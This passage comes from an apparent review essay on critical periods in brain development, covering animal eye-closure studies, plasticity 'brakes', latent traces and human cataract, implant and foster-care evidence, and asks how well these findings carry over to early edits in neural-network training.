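The first closure began within a week of birth in all three monkeys, but the early change resisted the swap only in the monkey swapped at one year, so starting early was not enough to make it last. That monkey's first closure was also much longer, but a few days of closure are enough to cause the change so soon after birth, so the extra length probably mattered less than the age at the swap. The early change seems to have become permanent because the cortex had lost plasticity by the time of the swap. An early edit to a network would have the same advantage only if the network became harder to change afterwards.

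Loss of plasticity isn't the whole explanation. Another monkey had one eye closed for nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived with both eyes open for four years. It slowly regained the use of the closed eye, which reached an acuity of 20/80 to 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other. But most cortical cells didn't respond to the eye that had been closed, even though the critical period was far from over when it reopened and the cortex could have changed back.

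Movshon (1976) describes the same pattern in kittens, where the cortex recovers surprisingly little even after a long period of normal vision within the window. With both eyes open, the eye that was never closed still has the stronger connections, so ordinary vision does little to reverse the imbalance. This fits the data hypothesis, since how long the change lasts depends on whether later experience counteracts it.

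### How windows open and close

In the standard account, which Hensch (2018) sets out in *Factors that Initiate and Terminate Critical Periods*, the window opens when inhibitory cells containing the protein parvalbumin mature. These cells control how readily nearby excitatory cells fire. Benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen inhibition, can open the window early. A further increase in inhibition seems to close it, and reducing inhibition in adults can reopen it.

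Other mechanisms then keep the window closed. Perineuronal nets, lattices of proteins and sugar chains around the parvalbumin cells, mature as the window ends. The protein Lynx1 appears at about the same time and dampens the effect of acetylcholine, a chemical signal that promotes plasticity. Hensch calls such molecules "brakes" because the adult cortex keeps much of its capacity to change but actively restrains it. Mice that lack one of them, the Nogo receptor, stay as plastic as young animals and recover their visual acuity without treatment after a long eye closure.

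Developmental windows close at different times. In Wiesel's monkeys at three weeks, fibres carrying signals from one class of cells could no longer regain lost space, but those from another class still could. Connections within the cortex stayed plastic longer than both sets of fibres.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, accept that the window closes but dispute that it has to open first, arguing that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. They argue that researchers miss this early effect because the usual measurement compares how strongly the two eyes drive the cells on one side of the brain. If researchers close the opposite-side eye in the first week after the eyes open, that eye's responses develop fairly normally, but the open eye's responses fail to strengthen as they should. The ratio between the eyes still looks like that of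 a normal young animal, so it doesn't reveal the harm.

On their account, maturing inhibition makes earlier changes more stable rather than starting the process. The changes become permanent when the synapses that bring signals into the cortex lose a type of receptor required for plasticity. Other connections within the cortex remain plastic, so an animal can keep learning while its basic visual processing stays the same. This is close to the foundation hypothesis, but it requires the brain to have a way to fix the foundation in place.

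### Reopening a window in adults

Pizzorusso, Medini and colleagues (2002), in *Reactivation of ocular dominance plasticity in the adult visual cortex*, used an enzyme to break down the perineuronal nets of adult rats and then closed one eye. The cells' responses shifted towards the open eye, as they do in young animals but not in untreated adults. They also found that raising animals in the dark made the nets form later, so the timing depends partly on experience.

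The same enzyme did much less for cats that already had poor vision in one eye. Vorobyov, Kwok and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Digesting Chondroitin Sulfate Proteoglycans on Plasticity*, kept one eye closed from about three weeks of age until at least three months, then reopened it and injected the enzyme into one side of the brain. The enzyme reduced the number of cells with a main component of the nets by 85%. But after two weeks with both eyes open, the deprived eye had recovered only slightly when the injection was on the opposite side of the brain, and not at all when it was on the same side.

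This was a harder test than the one in rats. Pizzorusso and colleagues tested whether new deprivation could change a normal cortex, while the cats had to recover from earlier deprivation through ordinary vision, which achieves little even in kittens. Removing a brake lets the cortex change, but recovery still depends on the right experience.

The window can also be reopened without an injection. Hensch describes studies in which adult rodents became more plastic after living in large, stimulating cages or in total darkness. *Light reintroduction after dark exposure reactivates plasticity in adults* attributes the effect of darkness in mice to the return of light, which triggers the breakdown of the material around the cells.

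### Traces that outlast the behaviour

An animal can also keep part of a change after its behaviour returns to normal. Eric Knudsen's group fitted young barn owls with prisms that shifted what they saw, and the owls' internal map of where sounds come from shifted to match. The map returned to normal after the group removed the prisms. When the owls wore the prisms again as adults, they could recover the shifted map much better than adults without that early experience could learn it.

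In *Prior experience enhances plasticity in adult visual cortex*, Hofer, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues (2006) found a similar effect in mice. They closed one eye, let the cells' responses recover, and many weeks later closed either the same eye or the other one. The second closure worked faster and had longer-lasting effects, but only when it was the same eye. This happened whether the first closure fell within the critical period or in adulthood.

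The group looked for the trace by following individual dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. *Experience leaves a lasting structural trace in cortical circuits* (2009) reports that eight days of eye closure in adult mice raised the density of spines on one type of cell from 399 to 434 per millimetre. The cells' eye preference recovers fully within about a week of reopening the eye, but many of the new spines remained weeks later. These spines shrank while vision was normal and grew again during a second closure. The second closure added no further spines, even though eye preference shifted faster than before.

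The researchers suggest that the new connections became inactive but remained in place, so the mice didn't have to rebuild them. This is plausible but not proven. They didn't remove the spines to see whether the advantage disappeared, and they tracked the spines' long-term survival in only 14 cells, all of which had clearly responded to the first closure.

In cats, briefly closing one eye early in life can also reduce the effect of closing the other eye later. *Early monocular deprivation reduces the capacity for neural plasticity* reports this for cats whose first closure came at the peak of the critical period, compared with cats of the same age that had no earlier closure.

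Researchers dispute whether these changes amount to rewiring. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out that most cells in the visual cortex receive signals from both eyes from the start, so closing one eye may only strengthen existing connections. Strengthening can't explain everything, because closing a monkey's eye at about six weeks, after the two eyes' fibres have separated, still makes the open eye's fibres expand. Wiesel takes this as a sign that they grow new branches. But such growth doesn't show that a brain area has taken on a new function, which is the claim Makin and Krakauer mainly dispute.

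### Evidence from people

Gorzek and Trachtenberg distinguish critical periods, when experience makes permanent changes, from sensitive periods, which are longer and whose effects later experience can still alter. In their example, adults can learn a new language, but people who didn't hear certain speech sounds early in life permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. *A Protracted Sensitive Period Regulates the Development of Cross-Modal Sound–Shape Associations* defines sensitive periods differently, as periods after which people can't fully acquire an ability.

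Researchers can't assign children to late treatment, so most human studies compare children who happened to get treatment at different ages. *Visual outcomes of dense pediatric cataract surgery in eastern China* cites a study by Birch of babies born with dense cataracts, which found that every three weeks of delay in the first 14 weeks of life reduced vision by about one line on an eye chart. Waiting from week 14 to week 31 made little further difference.

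Comparing these children with others whose cataracts developed later shows that each visual ability has its own window. *Motion perception*, a review, reports that four to eight months of clear vision after birth are enough for children to develop a normal ability to judge the overall direction of a moving pattern, even if cataracts then cloud their sight. Until at least age 10, losing clear vision can still harm the ability to read small letters, and into adolescence it can harm sensitivity to light at the edge of vision. The motion result is among the better human evidence that a short early experience can have a lasting benefit, because the children's early clear vision was followed by a period of poor vision.

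Other abilities survive even without early vision. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* finds that people born with cataracts still experience the illusion that the smaller of two equally heavy objects weighs more. Failures soon after surgery are harder to interpret, because the patients have had little time to learn. The children in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* had no depth perception a few days after their operations.

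Cochlear implants, which let deaf children hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, allow a similar comparison. *A Case Study Assessing the Auditory and Speech Development of Four Children* cites a study by Nicholas and Geers of 76 children aged three and a half to four and a half, who had all received an implant by age three. Only those who received it before age two had spoken language typical of their age. But *Language, cognitive, and speech in noise perception abilities of children* found no significant difference in language between children implanted at 12 to 18 months and those implanted at 19 to 24 months.

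Like many of the network experiments, these studies don't separate how early the intervention came from how long it has had to work. When tested at age four, a child who received an implant at one has had three years of hearing, while a child who received an implant at three has had only one year. The second child may need more time rather than an earlier implant. Hearing and language can also have separate windows. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* points out that deaf children who grow up with a sign language reach the usual milestones at the usual ages, so a child can learn a first language on time without hearing.

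The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is unusual because it assigned children to foster care at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would move to a foster family. They followed the children to age 16, along with 72 who had never lived in an institution. *Early stress exposure* reports that foster care improved cognitive recovery, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit still measurable at 16.

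This is strong evidence that better care helps and that some of the benefit lasts. It is weaker evidence about timing, because children were randomly assigned to move or stay, but not to move at a particular age. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that indiscriminate friendliness to strangers, one kind of attachment problem, fell more in children who were placed earlier. But those children had also spent less time in an institution and more time with a family.

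### How far the analogy holds

A standard network has no equivalent of a perineuronal net. Gradient descent applies the same rule at step 10 as at step 100,000, unless a developer lowers the learning rate or penalises changes to certain weights. Without those measures, a network becomes harder to change only as a side effect of training, and this effect is small in language models of ordinary size. The monkeys' early changes became permanent because their brains stopped adapting, so the animal experiments give no reason to expect an early edit to last in a network that keeps adapting.

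Order dependence carries over to neural networks because it needs only competition between connections, and Kleinman and colleagues produced it in networks with no brakes on plasticity. Latent traces carry over too. The speech models that had lost German relearned it in fewer steps, much as the mice adapted faster to a second eye closure. The traces may be less durable in networks, though, because the mice added new spines, while a network has a fixed number of weights and later training can overwrite the ones that hold the trace.

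The age at which an animal's critical period peaks does not translate into a percentage of pretraining. Kittens reach this peak at roughly the same age, around the fifth week, but the step at which a circuit forms in a network depends on the network's data and architecture.

Neural networks also lack the molecular brakes that can be released to restore plasticity in the brain. The closest equivalent is raising the learning rate, which repaired most of the damage in Pawlak's networks. But this makes every weight easier to change, including those that produce behaviour the developer wants to keep, whereas the brain's brakes act on particular cells and connections. In animals and people, as in the image classifiers, the clearest critical periods are for basic sensory abilities, so they are a poor guide to behaviour like refusal.

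Researchers could repeat the monkey experiment quite directly in a network. They would suppress a trait at the same early step in several copies, then start training each copy to restore it at a different later step, keeping the learning rate constant. If the trait returned equally quickly in every copy, the network would have no closing window for that trait. If it returned more slowly in copies where restoration started later, something in training other than the learning rate would be making the early change harder to reverse.
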